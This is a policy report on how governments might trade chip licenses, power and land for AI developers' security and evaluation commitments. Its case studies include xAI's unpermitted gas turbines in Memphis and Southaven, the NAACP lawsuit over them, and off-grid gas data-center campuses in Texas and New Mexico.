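# How AI developers can do without government-controlled chips, power and land

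## What governments can offer AI developers, and what it means to refuse

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable AI models. In the United States, the best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. To train such a model, a developer needs tens of thousands of specialized chips or more, enough electricity for a city, and a site with room for the chips and access to the power. Governments license chip exports, issue permits for power plants and own a good deal of land.

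A government can therefore offer a developer faster access to one of these inputs in exchange for commitments, such as guarding its models against theft or letting government scientists test them for dangerous abilities. A chip license, power supply or site granted on such terms is a *conditional input*. The developer can decline, so how much the government can ask for depends on what the developer can get without it. If the developer could be running just as soon with its own gas turbines on private land, the offer is worth little to it.

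### Chips, firm power and a site

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, described the physical requirements in early 2025, in the last part of its series *Compute in America*. OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4, its flagship model of 2023, on 25,000 GPUs (the chips that do most AI computing), which drew around 30 megawatts. Microsoft and OpenAI were reportedly planning a single supercomputer that, as early as 2028, would draw up to 5 gigawatts, about 167 times as much and roughly the output of several nuclear plants.

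Electricity is nonetheless a small part of the bill. By IFP's estimate, a data center built around Nvidia's H100 chip cost about $45,000 per chip. Spread over a working life of four years, that comes to $11,250 a year, while the electricity to run the chip for a year costs about $552. An owner who has paid that much for hardware wants it working day and night, which is why developers look for *firm* power, meaning power that does not stop when the wind drops or the sun sets. (Intermittent power with enough batteries would also do.)

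Developers care much more about when power arrives than about what it costs because delay is more expensive. On the same figures, doubling the electricity price would add only about 5 percent to the yearly cost of each chip. Each month that a finished data center waits for power wastes about $940 per chip, more than the cost of a year and a half of electricity. These figures are for the H100, which is now an old chip, and newer chips have different prices. But the ratio would have to change a great deal before a developer preferred cheap power next year to expensive power today.

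Control over electricity in the United States is divided. The local utility decides whether and when it can serve a large new customer, and state commissions regulate what utilities charge. New transmission lines take ten years to build on average, IFP reports, and neighbors often fight them. A developer can avoid much of this by generating electricity on its own side of the utility meter (*behind-the-meter generation*), but then it needs pollution permits, fuel and generating equipment. The equipment may be the hardest of these to get, and a quick permit is of little use without it. IFP cites reports that GE Vernova, the largest maker of gas turbines, had sold out its production beyond 2030.

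Land itself is rarely the problem. Data centers that serve users are usually near their customers, but a training cluster can go wherever there is power, so a developer can choose among private owners, states and the federal government. The federal Bureau of Land Management approved the first AI data center on public land in June 2026, according to Groetzinger (2026), *Is the Trump administration illegally authorizing data centers on public land?*, written for the Center for Western Priorities, an advocacy group.

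Building on federal land can also add delay. The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major actions before approving them, and this includes energy projects on federal land or with federal money. These reviews can take years. A company that builds on private land with its own money may not need one. So when the federal government promises fast permits on federal land, it is partly offering relief from a delay that the developer might not have faced elsewhere.

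### Building at home and building abroad

Chips are different because one government, that of the United States, has real control over them, but only when they leave the country. An *export license* is US government permission to ship controlled goods, including advanced AI chips, to certain countries or buyers. An American developer building in Texas doesn't need one to buy chips from Nvidia or another supplier, because that is an ordinary domestic purchase. Governments can therefore attach conditions only to this developer's power, land and permits.

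A foreign developer, or an American one that builds abroad, also has to deal with chip licensing. The first controls on AI chips, in 2022, were aimed mainly at China. The Commerce Department extended them to 43 more countries in 2023, many of them in the Middle East. In January 2025 it issued the "AI Diffusion Rule", which capped the number of chips that many foreign data centers could receive, but in May it announced that it would rescind the rule. IFP lists the risk of further controls among the reasons for American companies to build at home. It also lists reasons to build in the Gulf states, including cheap fuel and sovereign wealth funds that can pay the construction costs up front.

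Abroad, the US government can refuse developers chips, the input that is hardest to replace, but at home, where most of the leading developers do most of their building, it can mainly speed up or slow down projects. Discussions of "compute" as a lever over AI companies often conflate these two situations. An American company that builds overseas to avoid slow permits at home becomes subject to chip licensing, which gives Washington new leverage over the company.

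### The January 2025 executive order

The US government's closest official equivalent to a conditional offer is Executive Order 14141, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025), which President Biden signed on January 14, 2025, six days before he left office. The Departments of Defense and Energy were each to find, if possible, at least three sites on their own land suitable for a frontier AI data center, meaning one able to produce a model that roughly matches or beats the state of the art. Companies would then compete for leases. The departments were to announce winners by June 30, 2025, with construction to begin by the start of 2026 and full operation by the end of 2027.

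The conditions were in the lease. The two that bear most directly on AI risk were these:

- **Security.** The leaseholder had to follow federal technical standards for cyber, physical and supply-chain security. These covered everything developed, used or stored at the site, including *model weights*, the numbers that training produces and that anyone who wants to copy a model has to steal. The Commerce Department was to choose the standards.
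- **Model evaluation.** Whoever owned or operated the data center had to sign a memorandum of understanding with the AI Safety Institute, a federal body that studied and tested AI models. The memorandum would provide for joint research and evaluations, to assess national-security and other significant risks. It would apply to any model developed, modified, run or stored at the site.

Companies would also have had to disclose their investors and exclude any that the two departments judged a security risk. They would have had to take part in recurring assessments of their models' effects on national security, and to sell the government access to those models on terms at least as good as the market's.

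These duties were real but fairly light. The evaluation clause sets no standard that a model must meet and does not require developers to hold back a model that does badly. Both duties also covered little beyond the federal site. A developer that trained one model on federal land and another on private land would have owed the government evaluations of only the first, unless it later ran or stored the second at the federal site.

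Much of the burden of accepting came from other terms of the lease. The leaseholder had to bring enough new clean power to match the data center's consumption hour by hour. It had to pay fair market value for the land, and also pay for new transmission lines and the government's own environmental reviews. It had to plan to share spare computing capacity with startups, and to buy an appropriate share of American-made chips or help a domestic supplier qualify. Each requirement is defensible on its own merits, but none makes a model safer or harder to steal, and a developer weighing the offer would have considered their combined burden.

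Nobody had time to build on these terms before President Trump revoked the order on July 23, 2025, through Executive Order 14318, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025). The new order keeps the benefits and adds to them. It directs the Commerce Department to launch financial support, which could include loans, grants and tax incentives, and directs agencies to shorten environmental reviews and open up federal sites. A data center project can qualify in several ways, including by adding more than 100 megawatts of demand or committing $500 million in capital. The new order does not replace the old one's duties on model weights and evaluations. A developer can now seek federal help without promising anything about its models, although an agency might still write security terms into a particular lease, and leases on military bases are subject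 to the bases' security needs.

### Special Compute Zones

The IFP proposal dates from the months between the two orders and is partly a criticism of the first. A *Special Compute Zone* would be a region where the federal government helps companies build training clusters of at least 5 gigawatts, about fifty times the size of the largest at the time. In return, the companies would commit to much stronger security.

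IFP argues that competition discourages developers from spending on security. Suppose one of two rival developers tries to keep out the hacking groups that work for the Chinese state. It has to spend money and time screening staff, restricting access to the model weights and perhaps redesigning its data centers, while the other developer does none of this and pulls ahead. Both can foresee this, so each spends less than it would if it were sure the other was spending too. IFP calls the result a market failure, since much of the harm from a theft would fall on the public. It relies on a 2024 report from the research organization RAND, which found that protecting models from the most sophisticated attackers would take far more investment than companies were on course to make.

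IFP prefers to offer developers easier and faster access to energy in return for meeting a security standard, although a government could order all of them to meet it. IFP considers this access the most valuable thing the United States can offer these companies. If secure developers also get power sooner, security no longer puts them at a competitive disadvantage.

IFP wants the president to use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct industry for national defense, to move data centers' orders for turbines and transformers to the front of manufacturers' queues. The government would also use the act to provide loans and possibly to bypass some environmental reviews. In return, companies would have to meet existing federal security standards, including the top tier of the Pentagon's certification for contractors. They would also have to go beyond those standards, which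 IFP doesn't think would stop the best attackers. Government agencies would help by testing defenses, screening staff and tracking hardware shipments.

Governments have attached conditions like these before. Companies that took federal subsidies for chip factories under the CHIPS and Science Act had to agree not to expand certain advanced manufacturing in countries such as China, and the Commerce Department can take back the money if they break the terms.

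IFP complained that Biden's order lacked a full plan to speed up permits or relieve the turbine shortage, insisted on clean power when gas was the quickest source, and set security terms that were too weak. But the commitments in IFP's own bargain cover only theft and sabotage, and include nothing like the order's model evaluations. A developer could meet every one and still choose to release a dangerous model.

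The proposal's weak point is that companies have alternatives. By IFP's own account of the energy market, they were already turning to on-site gas plants and to the Gulf. In early 2025, the turbine shortage made on-site gas look slow and the export rules made the Gulf look risky. The bargain is attractive only as long as those problems last.

### When a developer accepts

A developer's *outside option* is the best it can do if it refuses the government's offer. This might be a gas plant on private land, a campus abroad, rented chips, or a longer wait for a grid connection. A *holdout developer* is one that declines commitments others have accepted.

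Three quantities settle the decision, at least for a developer that thinks only of its own interests. Let *V* be the value of the offer to the developer, before it pays for any commitments. Let *C* be the cost of the commitments, and *O* the value of the outside option. The developer accepts if what is left of the offer after the commitments is at least as good as the alternative, that is, if *V* − *C* ≥ *O*. The same condition, turned around, is more useful:

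*C* ≤ *V* − *O*

A developer will accept a government's offer only if the commitments attached burden it by no more than the value of the offer minus the value of its best alternative. That difference is the most a government can ask for. If the developer finds a better alternative, the limit falls by the amount of the improvement. If the alternative is as good as the offer, the government can get only commitments that place no burden on the developer.

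*C* includes only what the commitments add. Every developer has its own reasons to protect its weights from thieves, so *C* excludes security it would have bought anyway. It includes delay, which may well be the largest item given what idle chips cost. *O* should include every drawback of going it alone, such as lawsuits over air pollution or the chance that a foreign government changes its mind.

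In these terms, Biden's order offered a modest *V*, since the land came at market price and with federal reviews attached, and requirements unrelated to safety inflated *C*. IFP would raise *V* with turbines and loans, and lower *C* by having government agencies do some of the security work. Trump's order changed *O*. Once any large project can seek federal land, loans and quick permits without making commitments, those benefits are part of the outside option. A later administration that wanted commitments would have to offer something better or stop offering those benefits without them.

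The inequality treats each developer as if it were alone, but the value of holding out depends partly on what rivals do. If rivals have accepted commitments that slow them down, the holdout gains on them, which creates the same competitive pressure that IFP wanted to relieve.

### Commitments without incentives in late 2026

An *incentive-based coalition* is a group of developers that keep shared safety or security commitments because members receive benefits that non-members do not. No such coalition of frontier developers appears to be operating in December 2026, although developers have made shared commitments that bring no visible reward.

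On September 29, 2026, Trump and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI (which later reports list under SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new official term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control: monitoring of models during training and deployment, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding", and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as telling the industry to police itself.

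Deadlines followed in early December. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by December 31, and to have minimum internal standards in place by January 31, 2027. The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

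None of these three accounts mentions a chip license, power supply or site that goes only to signers. Trump backed more data centers at around the same time, judging by the headline of TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026). But the 2025 order on permits already offers help to any large enough project, regardless of who sponsors it or what the sponsor has signed. Microsoft and Amazon, which both build data centers on an enormous scale, are not among the six signers, yet the order gives them the same access to federal land and finance. It would be a stretch to call them holdouts, because that would mean they had turned something down.

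In a similar earlier measure, Trump signed an order in June 2026 that lets developers give national-security agencies early access to their most cyber-capable models. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) notes that participation is voluntary and that the order gives the government no power to block a release.

Six companies signed an accord that offered them nothing, which may seem odd given the inequality. One explanation is that a company that already has a safety team and a board can meet much of the accord with modest changes. Another is that signing brought unwritten rewards, such as the president's goodwill or a better chance of avoiding binding rules (the accord leaves open the possibility of later laws). Both explanations are probably true to some degree, but neither gives much reason to expect the companies to accept demanding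 commitments on the same terms.

The obstacles to demanding commitments had been visible two weeks earlier. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Musk had all said that AI development needed to slow down. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) pointed out that any of the leading companies could in theory slow down whenever it liked, but listed three obstacles to doing so together: competition at home and abroad, the profit motive, and resistance from Trump. The first two are much the same pressures that IFP had described for security.

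### Speed as the usual motive

Developers have found many ways around the ordinary supply of power, land and chips, from xAI's gas turbines in Memphis to the Huawei processors on which some Chinese developers rely, but most of these were not refusals of government conditions. American companies that built their own power plants were usually trying to get around the queue for a grid connection, and for most of the period no one was offering them a quicker connection in exchange for safety commitments. In a small but typical example from IFP, developers in Oregon who wanted to turn a disused tile factory into a data center learned that the local power company would first have to carry out a lengthy study, so they decided to build their own power source. US export controls had cut Chinese developers off from the best chips, but they were not turning down a safety bargain either.

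This makes such cases indirect evidence. They can show how good the outside option is, including how soon the turbines were running, what they cost, which regulators or neighbors objected, and whether the objections made any difference. Because no commitment was involved, they can't show how much a developer would pay to avoid a particular one.

Companies that go to such lengths to save a few months would presumably value a government offer that saved them as much time, and might accept substantial demands in return. But they might try just as hard to avoid a commitment that delayed them by the same amount. Their decision would therefore depend largely on the commitment. An evaluation that government scientists can run while training continues may barely delay a developer, whereas security against a foreign intelligence service could require rebuilding the data center.

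## xAI's gas turbines in Memphis and Southaven

Elon Musk's xAI has twice started up a data center on gas turbines that had no air permit, first in Memphis, Tennessee, in 2024 and then in Southaven, Mississippi, beginning in August 2025. The Southaven site is less than ten miles away, across the state line, and within a year it rivaled the largest power plants in Mississippi. Musk's SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026 and folded it into a unit called SpaceXAI, though the lawsuit over the turbines still uses the old name.

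### Colossus 1 in Memphis

In June 2024 xAI announced that it was building the world's largest AI supercomputer, now called Colossus 1, beside the historically Black neighborhood of Boxtown. Within a few months members of the public had discovered that 35 gas turbines were powering it, all without permits, according to the NAACP's *Notice of Intent to Sue for Violations of the Clean Air Act* (2026). (The NAACP is a civil rights organization, and the letter mainly concerns xAI's later plant in Southaven.)

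The Memphis turbines were *bridge power*, on-site generation that a data center uses until its grid connection arrives. More than 30 of them ran for over a year before xAI got a permit in July 2025, according to *xAI gets air permit for unauthorized gas turbines* (Wittenberg, 2026). The Shelby County permit covers 15 turbines. By the end of the summer, Colossus 1 was also getting electricity from the federally owned Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA). The NAACP had threatened in June to sue over the unpermitted turbines and later challenged the permit.

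### When a gas plant needs major-source review

Under the Clean Air Act, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) limits the concentration of certain pollutants in outdoor air, and each state writes a plan for staying within those limits. Once the EPA approves the plan, federal courts can enforce it. In places that officially meet the limits, as Southaven's county does, a company planning a large new source of pollution must go through *major-source review* before starting construction.

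For gas turbines like xAI's, the review applies to any plant with the potential to emit 250 tons a year of a regulated pollutant. The most important pollutant here is nitrogen oxides, a group of gases that help form smog. *Potential to emit* means what the plant would release if it ran at full capacity all year. The calculation takes enforceable limits into account, so a company can get below 250 tons by accepting a permit that caps the plant's running hours or emissions.

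xAI took that route for the 15 turbines in Memphis. Its affiliate applied for a permit as a "synthetic minor" source, which is the term for a plant that would be major without such caps. Hazardous pollutants have a separate line of 10 tons a year for any single one. The application put formaldehyde, a carcinogen, at 9.5 tons.

A company whose plant is over the 250-ton line must use modeling to show that the plant will not push pollution in the surrounding air past federal limits, and the public gets a chance to comment. The company must also meet emission limits based on *best available control technology*, which the regulator sets plant by plant according to the greatest reduction achievable after weighing costs and energy use. For a gas turbine, that can mean selective catalytic reduction, which uses a catalyst to break down nitrogen oxides in the exhaust. xAI's application for a permanent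 plant in Southaven listed nitrogen oxides at 2 parts per million for turbines with this equipment. xAI's consultant gave 25 parts per million for a larger, trailer-mounted model that the company ran without it.

Vehicles and many portable engines fall under different rules. A diesel generator on a building site, for example, generally counts as a mobile source if it stays there for no more than a year. xAI argued that a gas turbine on a trailer is also a mobile source. The plaintiffs say each turbine is about 100 feet long and weighs more than 200,000 pounds, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's analysis of the case, *DOJ Motion Raises Questions About Clean Air Act Citizen Suits* (2026).

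The NAACP's *Complaint* (2026) counters that a machine already covered by the federal performance standards for stationary sources cannot also be a mobile source, and that those standards cover all but the smallest gas turbines. The standards define a turbine as stationary if it does not propel itself while it works, even if it sits on a vehicle. When the EPA revised them on January 15, 2026, it repeated that a turbine on a trailer can still count as stationary. Greenberg Traurig cautions that the two sides may dispute whether a definition from the performance standards also governs permits.

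### Across the state line

xAI bought the building for its second data center, Colossus 2, in March 2025. It stands in the Whitehaven neighborhood of Memphis, just north of the Mississippi line. The grid could not deliver enough electricity on xAI's timetable, according to Gaffney (2026), in *SpaceXAI’s Colossus data center is fueling a massive backlash*, so the company decided to generate its own. In July its subsidiary MZX Tech bought a site in Southaven, on the other side of the line. The gas burns in Mississippi and the electricity goes to Tennessee.

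xAI planned to build a permanent 1.2-gigawatt gas plant at the site and accepted that it needed a permit before construction. It planned to run temporary turbines until the permit came through. On July 25, 2025, xAI described the temporary turbines in an email to the Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality, saying it believed the rules allowed them. The department agreed four days later that the turbines would be exempt from the permit requirement because they were "mobile", each staying on a flatbed trailer, and "temporary", each staying for less than twelve months. In the same letter, the department implored xAI to keep emissions down because the county's air was already poor. The first three turbines arrived on August 1.

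The legal basis for the exemption was weak. Mississippi requires a permit even for many plants below the 250-ton threshold, and its rules list fifteen kinds of equipment that don't need one. The list includes mobile sources, but the NAACP points out that it doesn't include temporary use, so a short stay would not exempt turbines that weren't mobile.

xAI may have chosen Mississippi because of its regulator. The timing fits, since the purchase came within weeks of the NAACP's threat to sue in Memphis. A senior xAI manager also said that month that the company would be "copying and pasting" what it had done at Colossus 1. The NAACP took this to mean more unpermitted turbines, although he could have meant the design as a whole. The price of the land or access to gas may have mattered as much as the regulator.

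Whatever the motive, the move gave xAI a different regulator under the same federal law, and the 250-ton threshold applies in both states. A developer that chooses its state carefully can get a favorable reading of the rules and a quick decision. That helps a company in a hurry, but the favorable reading lasts only until a federal court disagrees with it.

Mississippi published a draft permit for the permanent plant in January 2026 and on March 10 issued the final one, which covers 41 turbines with a combined capacity of 1.2 gigawatts. The permit did not cover the temporary turbines already running on the site, so it did not settle whether they had needed a permit.

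### From 3 turbines to 69

Published counts of the temporary turbines vary widely, mostly because xAI kept adding more. Even while the first units were arriving, the plan grew from the 16 turbines that the company's consultant told the state to expect in August 2025 to 18 by September 10. The NAACP's early counts come from the consultant's emails and from aerial and satellite photographs. For later counts, Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk’s xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026) relied on court filings, while Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI is running 59 unpermitted gas turbines, twice what it has admitted*, used regulators' emails. The highest count comes from the state and matches the number that the company agreed to remove, according to Nguyen (2026), in *SpaceXAI to remove 69 temporary turbines at Southaven facility by 2027*.

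| Date | Temporary turbines on site | Source |
|---|---|---|
| August 18, 2025 | 3 | Consultant's email (NAACP) |
| October 31, 2025 | 18 | Aerial photographs (NAACP) |
| January 3 to April 7, 2026 | 27, about 495 megawatts | Aerial and satellite photographs (NAACP) |
| June 2026 | 57 | Court filings (Route Fifty) |
| Reported July 14, 2026 | 59 | Regulators' emails (Stanciuc) |
| July 2026 | 69, about 1,775 megawatts | State count (Gaffney); removal agreement (Nguyen) |

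The NAACP complaint's figure of 27 turbines was therefore correct when the complaint was filed in April but badly out of date by the summer. The last two rows differ by ten turbines, so either ten more arrived within a few weeks or the emails were already somewhat old. By July the temporary plant had about one and a half times the capacity of the permanent plant it was standing in for.

Thermal images of the site from October 31, 2025, show at least nine of the 18 turbines running. In December the consultant said that all 18 were working and that another nine would start once they had pollution controls.

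In late July 2026 the company agreed with the state to remove all 69 turbines, which would take a year (Campbell, 2026, *SpaceXAI says it will take a year*). This was a smaller concession than it sounds, because at least 42 of the turbines had arrived after April 7, and clearing the site by the middle of 2027 is close to what the state's twelve-month limit already required. At the end of August the company announced that it had shut down the first 11 (Bennett, 2026, *SpaceXAI says 11 turbines shut down at Southaven facility*).

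### The NAACP's lawsuit

The Clean Air Act allows private parties to sue a polluter when regulators have not acted. In such a *citizen suit*, a court can order the polluter to stop and impose fines, paid to the US Treasury, of up to $124,426 a day for each violation. The NAACP and its Mississippi branch sued xAI and MZX Tech on April 14, 2026, in federal court in Mississippi. In May they asked the judge to order the turbines shut down during the case, and she scheduled a hearing on that request for August 24. The turbines were still running in October.

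On June 15 the Justice Department asked to join the case and have it dismissed for good. The Act lets the United States join any citizen suit, and the department argued in *The United States’ Motion for Intervention and Dismissal* (2026) that this right must include the right to end the suit, since the government is the Act's main enforcer and private plaintiffs only fill gaps. It also argued that the Constitution gives the executive branch the power to enforce federal law, so private parties cannot continue a case that the executive wants dropped.

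Before this case, the United States had never joined a citizen suit against a private defendant to argue that the court must dismiss it, according to *A Legal Challenge with Major Implications for Citizen Suits*, an analysis from Harvard's Environmental and Energy Law Program. Congress barred citizen suits where the government is already "diligently prosecuting" its own case, but here the government wanted to block the suit without bringing a case.

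Greenberg Traurig also points out that enforcement discretion normally means deciding how hard to pursue a company that has broken a rule, whereas neither the EPA nor the state had told xAI that it needed the permit. If the government can call that "discretion" too, it can stop citizen suits in exactly the situations for which Congress created them.

The government asked the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, to pause the case, but the court refused because the district judge had not yet ruled. On October 19 the district court held that the United States could join the suit but could not end it on its own authority. According to *Judge throws out U.S. DOJ attempt to deny communities' day in court* (2026), a press release from Earthjustice, one of the groups representing the NAACP, the court found no "fairly possible" reading of the Act that would give the government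 the right to end the suit.

xAI's own motion to dismiss failed on October 30, in a ruling that drew press coverage in early November. Judge Debra M. Brown held that the turbines are not exempt as mobile sources, according to Stan (2026), in *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*. She accepted that the state had "fairly notified" xAI of its view but did not consider the court bound by it. She also rejected the argument that citizen suits are unconstitutional, because the plaintiffs are suing on their own behalf over harm to themselves.

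xAI has therefore lost its main legal defense, at least at this stage, but it has not yet lost the case. The NAACP still has to prove its facts, including how much the turbines could emit, and the judge would then decide on fines and remedies. The state's letter may help xAI there, since a company that asked its regulator first looks better than one that did not. Either side could also appeal. In late November Earthjustice's *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities*, the group's web page on the case, listed no ruling after October 30.

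### Washington takes xAI's side

In the lawsuit, the federal government went to court to protect xAI, which had obtained its power without making any security or safety commitments. This matters for conditional inputs because the federal government is the one most likely to offer AI developers power in return for such commitments.

The department's reasons mainly concerned energy policy and national security, and had little to do with air quality. It cited presidential orders that make energy infrastructure a pressing priority and American dominance in AI a national policy. It also attached a sworn statement from Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer. Stanley described Grok, the model that xAI trains at Colossus 2, as one of four leading proprietary models able to support national-security work, and one of three suited to critical operations on classified networks.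 He credited Grok with helping US forces strike 2,000 targets within 96 hours in an operation called Epic Fury. On October 12, xAI told the appeals court that the military was relying on Grok for targeting in an ongoing conflict, according to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Tells Court Military Uses Grok for Targeting* (2026).

The administration had also been encouraging developers to generate their own electricity. In early March 2026, technology companies pledged at the White House to pay for the power their data centers use, including by generating it themselves. Gwynne Shotwell, the president of SpaceX, promised 1.2 gigawatts for Colossus 2 and the same approach for every later data center. Mississippi issued the permit a week later. Wittenberg reports this sequence but does not claim that the pledge led to the permit. The pledge was a commitment to the government, but it was meant to protect other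 electricity customers and did nothing to make Grok safer or harder to steal.

Legal risk was the largest drawback of xAI's reliance on gas turbines, and the Justice Department tried to remove it by asking the court to dismiss the entire case, which would have left xAI with no conditions to meet. If the motion had succeeded, other developers could have expected the same protection whenever federal officials liked what they were building, and an offer of properly permitted power would have been worth less to them all.

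The Pentagon's dependence on Grok makes the problem worse, because an official who has sworn that the model is a matter of "paramount national security" cannot easily threaten to withhold its electricity a year later. The Pentagon also has leverage as a customer. It awarded xAI a contract worth up to $200 million in 2025, and it could write security terms into contracts like that one. But a developer that didn't want the military's business could ignore those terms.

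The courts limited how much Washington could do for xAI. Mississippi's governor, the Pentagon and the Justice Department all wanted the case to end, but it went ahead because a civil rights organization had the right to sue. No official can promise a developer that an unpermitted plant is safe from lawsuits by its neighbors. A permit that survives a court challenge is therefore valuable to developers, and a government could demand something in return for it.

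### The public bodies xAI still needed

xAI built its own power supply, but it could not do without public bodies. In Memphis it needed an air permit from the county and grid power from TVA, which reaches customers there through the city's utility, Memphis Light, Gas and Water. In Mississippi it needed the state's letter before the first turbine arrived, then the permit for the permanent plant, and finally an agreement on removing the temporary units.

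These bodies used little of their leverage. Mississippi's letter set conditions (trailers and a twelve-month limit), but the department only made a plea about the pollution itself. None of the local bodies was in a position to ask about AI. An air regulator can require a catalyst on an exhaust stack, but it has no authority over how a company guards its model weights or tests a model before release. If developers mostly deal with counties and state agencies, most of the officials whose approval they need cannot ask for the commitments that matter for AI risk.

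TVA is different because the federal government owns it. A president could try to reward security commitments by steering TVA's power toward developers that had made them, but there is no sign that anyone attempted this at Colossus 1. The opportunity was potentially larger at Colossus 2. In May 2025 the city utility said it had discussed options for up to 1.1 gigawatts of grid power there, nearly as much as the permanent gas plant would produce, although xAI had not made a final request. Two months later xAI was buying land for turbines. Federal control of TVA gives the government leverage only over developers that are willing to wait for TVA's power.

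### Months gained

The fairest way to measure the time the turbines saved is to compare them with the lawful version of the same plan, a gas plant on the same site with a permit. xAI applied for the permit in July 2025 and received it on March 10, 2026. It could not legally have started building the permanent plant until then, a little over seven months after the first temporary turbines arrived on August 1, 2025. If it had waited for the permit and then built at the same pace, every turbine would have come on about seven months later than it did.

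The true figure is probably higher, because major-source review would also have required better pollution controls, which take time to install. Some of the turbines that xAI expected on site by December 18 still lacked finished catalytic equipment on January 8. Waiting for the grid might have taken even longer, though nobody has published a date by which the utility could have supplied Colossus 2. xAI probably gained about a year at Colossus 1, where turbines ran for over a year before the permit.

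The federal sites under Biden's January 2025 order were not due to be fully running until the end of 2027. Musk announced on January 17, 2026, that Colossus 2 was running, and called it the world's first gigawatt training cluster. The 27 turbines then on site could produce only about half a gigawatt, so either other sources supplied the rest or the cluster was drawing less than a gigawatt. Even if Musk exaggerated, xAI was training models well over a year before a leaseholder under the order would have reached full operation.

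Those months were worth a great deal of money. The energy-data firm Cleanview, cited by Gaffney, estimates that AI data centers can bring in $10 million to $12 million a year per megawatt. At the lower end, 495 megawatts would earn about $13.6 million a day. Even if the court counted each of the 27 turbines as a separate violation, the maximum fine would be about $3.4 million a day, a quarter of that revenue. The comparison is rough, because revenue is not profit and xAI also uses Colossus 2 to train its own model, but the error would have to be very large for the fines to outweigh the value of the power.

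An order to shut the turbines down would have hurt xAI far more, since it would have left some of the most expensive hardware in the world idle. But xAI benefited from how slowly courts work, because a plaintiff trying to stop temporary power has to win before that power is no longer needed. The first ruling on whether the turbines were exempt came 15 months after they began to arrive. By then the company had a permit for its permanent plant and had agreed to remove the temporary turbines.

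### Who bore the cost

Most of the harm fell on people who had no part in the decision. The NAACP estimates that the original 27 turbines could emit about 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, nearly seven times the threshold for major-source review. They could also emit about 19 tons of formaldehyde and 180 tons of fine particles, which researchers have linked to heart and lung disease and early death. Earthjustice estimates that the larger 2026 fleet could emit more than 5,000 tons of nitrogen oxides and more than 47 tons of formaldehyde a year.

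These are the plaintiffs' estimates of what the turbines could release. Actual emissions may have been lower, particularly when many units stood idle, or higher. A permit would have limited pollution and required monitoring. Because the turbines were exempt, there is no public record of their emissions, which would have been the best evidence of how much harm the lack of limits caused.

The local air was already bad. Southaven's county officially meets the federal limits, but monitors there and in Memphis have recorded ozone above the federal standard for several years. The American Lung Association gave both counties an F for ozone in 2024. Nitrogen oxides help form ozone, and ozone makes asthma worse. A full review would have let a regulator consider this pollution and the plant's distance from the nearest homes (half a mile) and an elementary school (about a mile).

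The turbines are also noisy. Gaffney describes a constant drone, like a plane that keeps taking off and never leaves, which a $7 million sound wall does little to muffle. Taylor Logsdon, who lives nearby, told her that the noise keeps her children awake and that the family could not afford to move. Other residents have brought a separate class action against xAI over lost sleep and falling property values.

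The company has suffered little political harm so far. SpaceX raised $75 billion when it went public in June 2026, two months after the NAACP sued. Musk announced two more data centers at Southaven in the same week as the October 30 ruling (Harress, 2026, *Two more SpaceXAI data centers planned for Southaven*). The company has also added eight converted jet engines to power its Mississippi data center, this time with permits, though there are concerns about carbon monoxide (Tom's Hardware, *Elon Musk's xAI installs eight converted jet engines*).

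Other developers may find it harder to copy xAI by running turbines on trailers without a permit. Judge Brown's ruling does not bind courts elsewhere, but a federal judge has now rejected the idea that such turbines don't need one. Even before the ruling, the law firm Greenberg Traurig was advising companies to treat a state agency's approval as important but not conclusive.

A developer that lost the exemption would still have a good alternative to a federal offer. In Mississippi the full review took about eight months from application to permit, including public comment. A federal promise of faster permits could at most have saved xAI those eight months and spared it the legal risk of not waiting for the permit.

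## Off-grid gas campuses in Texas and New Mexico

xAI used gas turbines on trailers as a stopgap. OpenAI and the cloud company Oracle want a longer-lasting power supply for two of their largest data centers, and plan to run more than a gigawatt of computers at each on purpose-built, off-grid gas plants. Both campuses are part of Stargate, OpenAI's data center program. The campus in Shackelford County, Texas, was about to start up in September 2026. At Project Jupiter, in southern New Mexico, finished buildings still had no electricity in November, and the developers had no air permit for the power plant.

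The two projects have the same customers and are both well funded. They differ mostly in how many public bodies could block them.

### How a data center can relate to the grid

A data center with its own power plant may still depend heavily on the grid. The article *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?* (Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026), from the research firm SemiAnalysis, distinguishes four arrangements.

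| Arrangement | Normal source of power | What the grid does |
|---|---|---|
| Grid-supplied | The grid | Supplies everything; on-site generators are for emergencies |
| Grid-parallel | The grid and an on-site plant | Supplies power up to an agreed import limit |
| Export-only | An on-site plant | Takes surplus power but does not supply the data center |
| Off-grid | An on-site plant | Nothing |

Grid-parallel data centers vary widely in how much they rely on the grid. One that needs 1,000 megawatts, has 250 megawatts of its own generation and can import the full 1,000 is close to an ordinary utility customer. If it instead has a 1,200-megawatt plant and can import only 250, the plant must supply at least 750 megawatts whenever the data center runs at full load. The second arrangement needs much less transmission capacity, and Texas rules expressly allow for it.

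Like an off-grid campus, an export-only site gets all its power from next door. But it is still electrically connected to the grid, so the grid's other generators help keep its frequency steady, whereas an off-grid campus has to control its own frequency.

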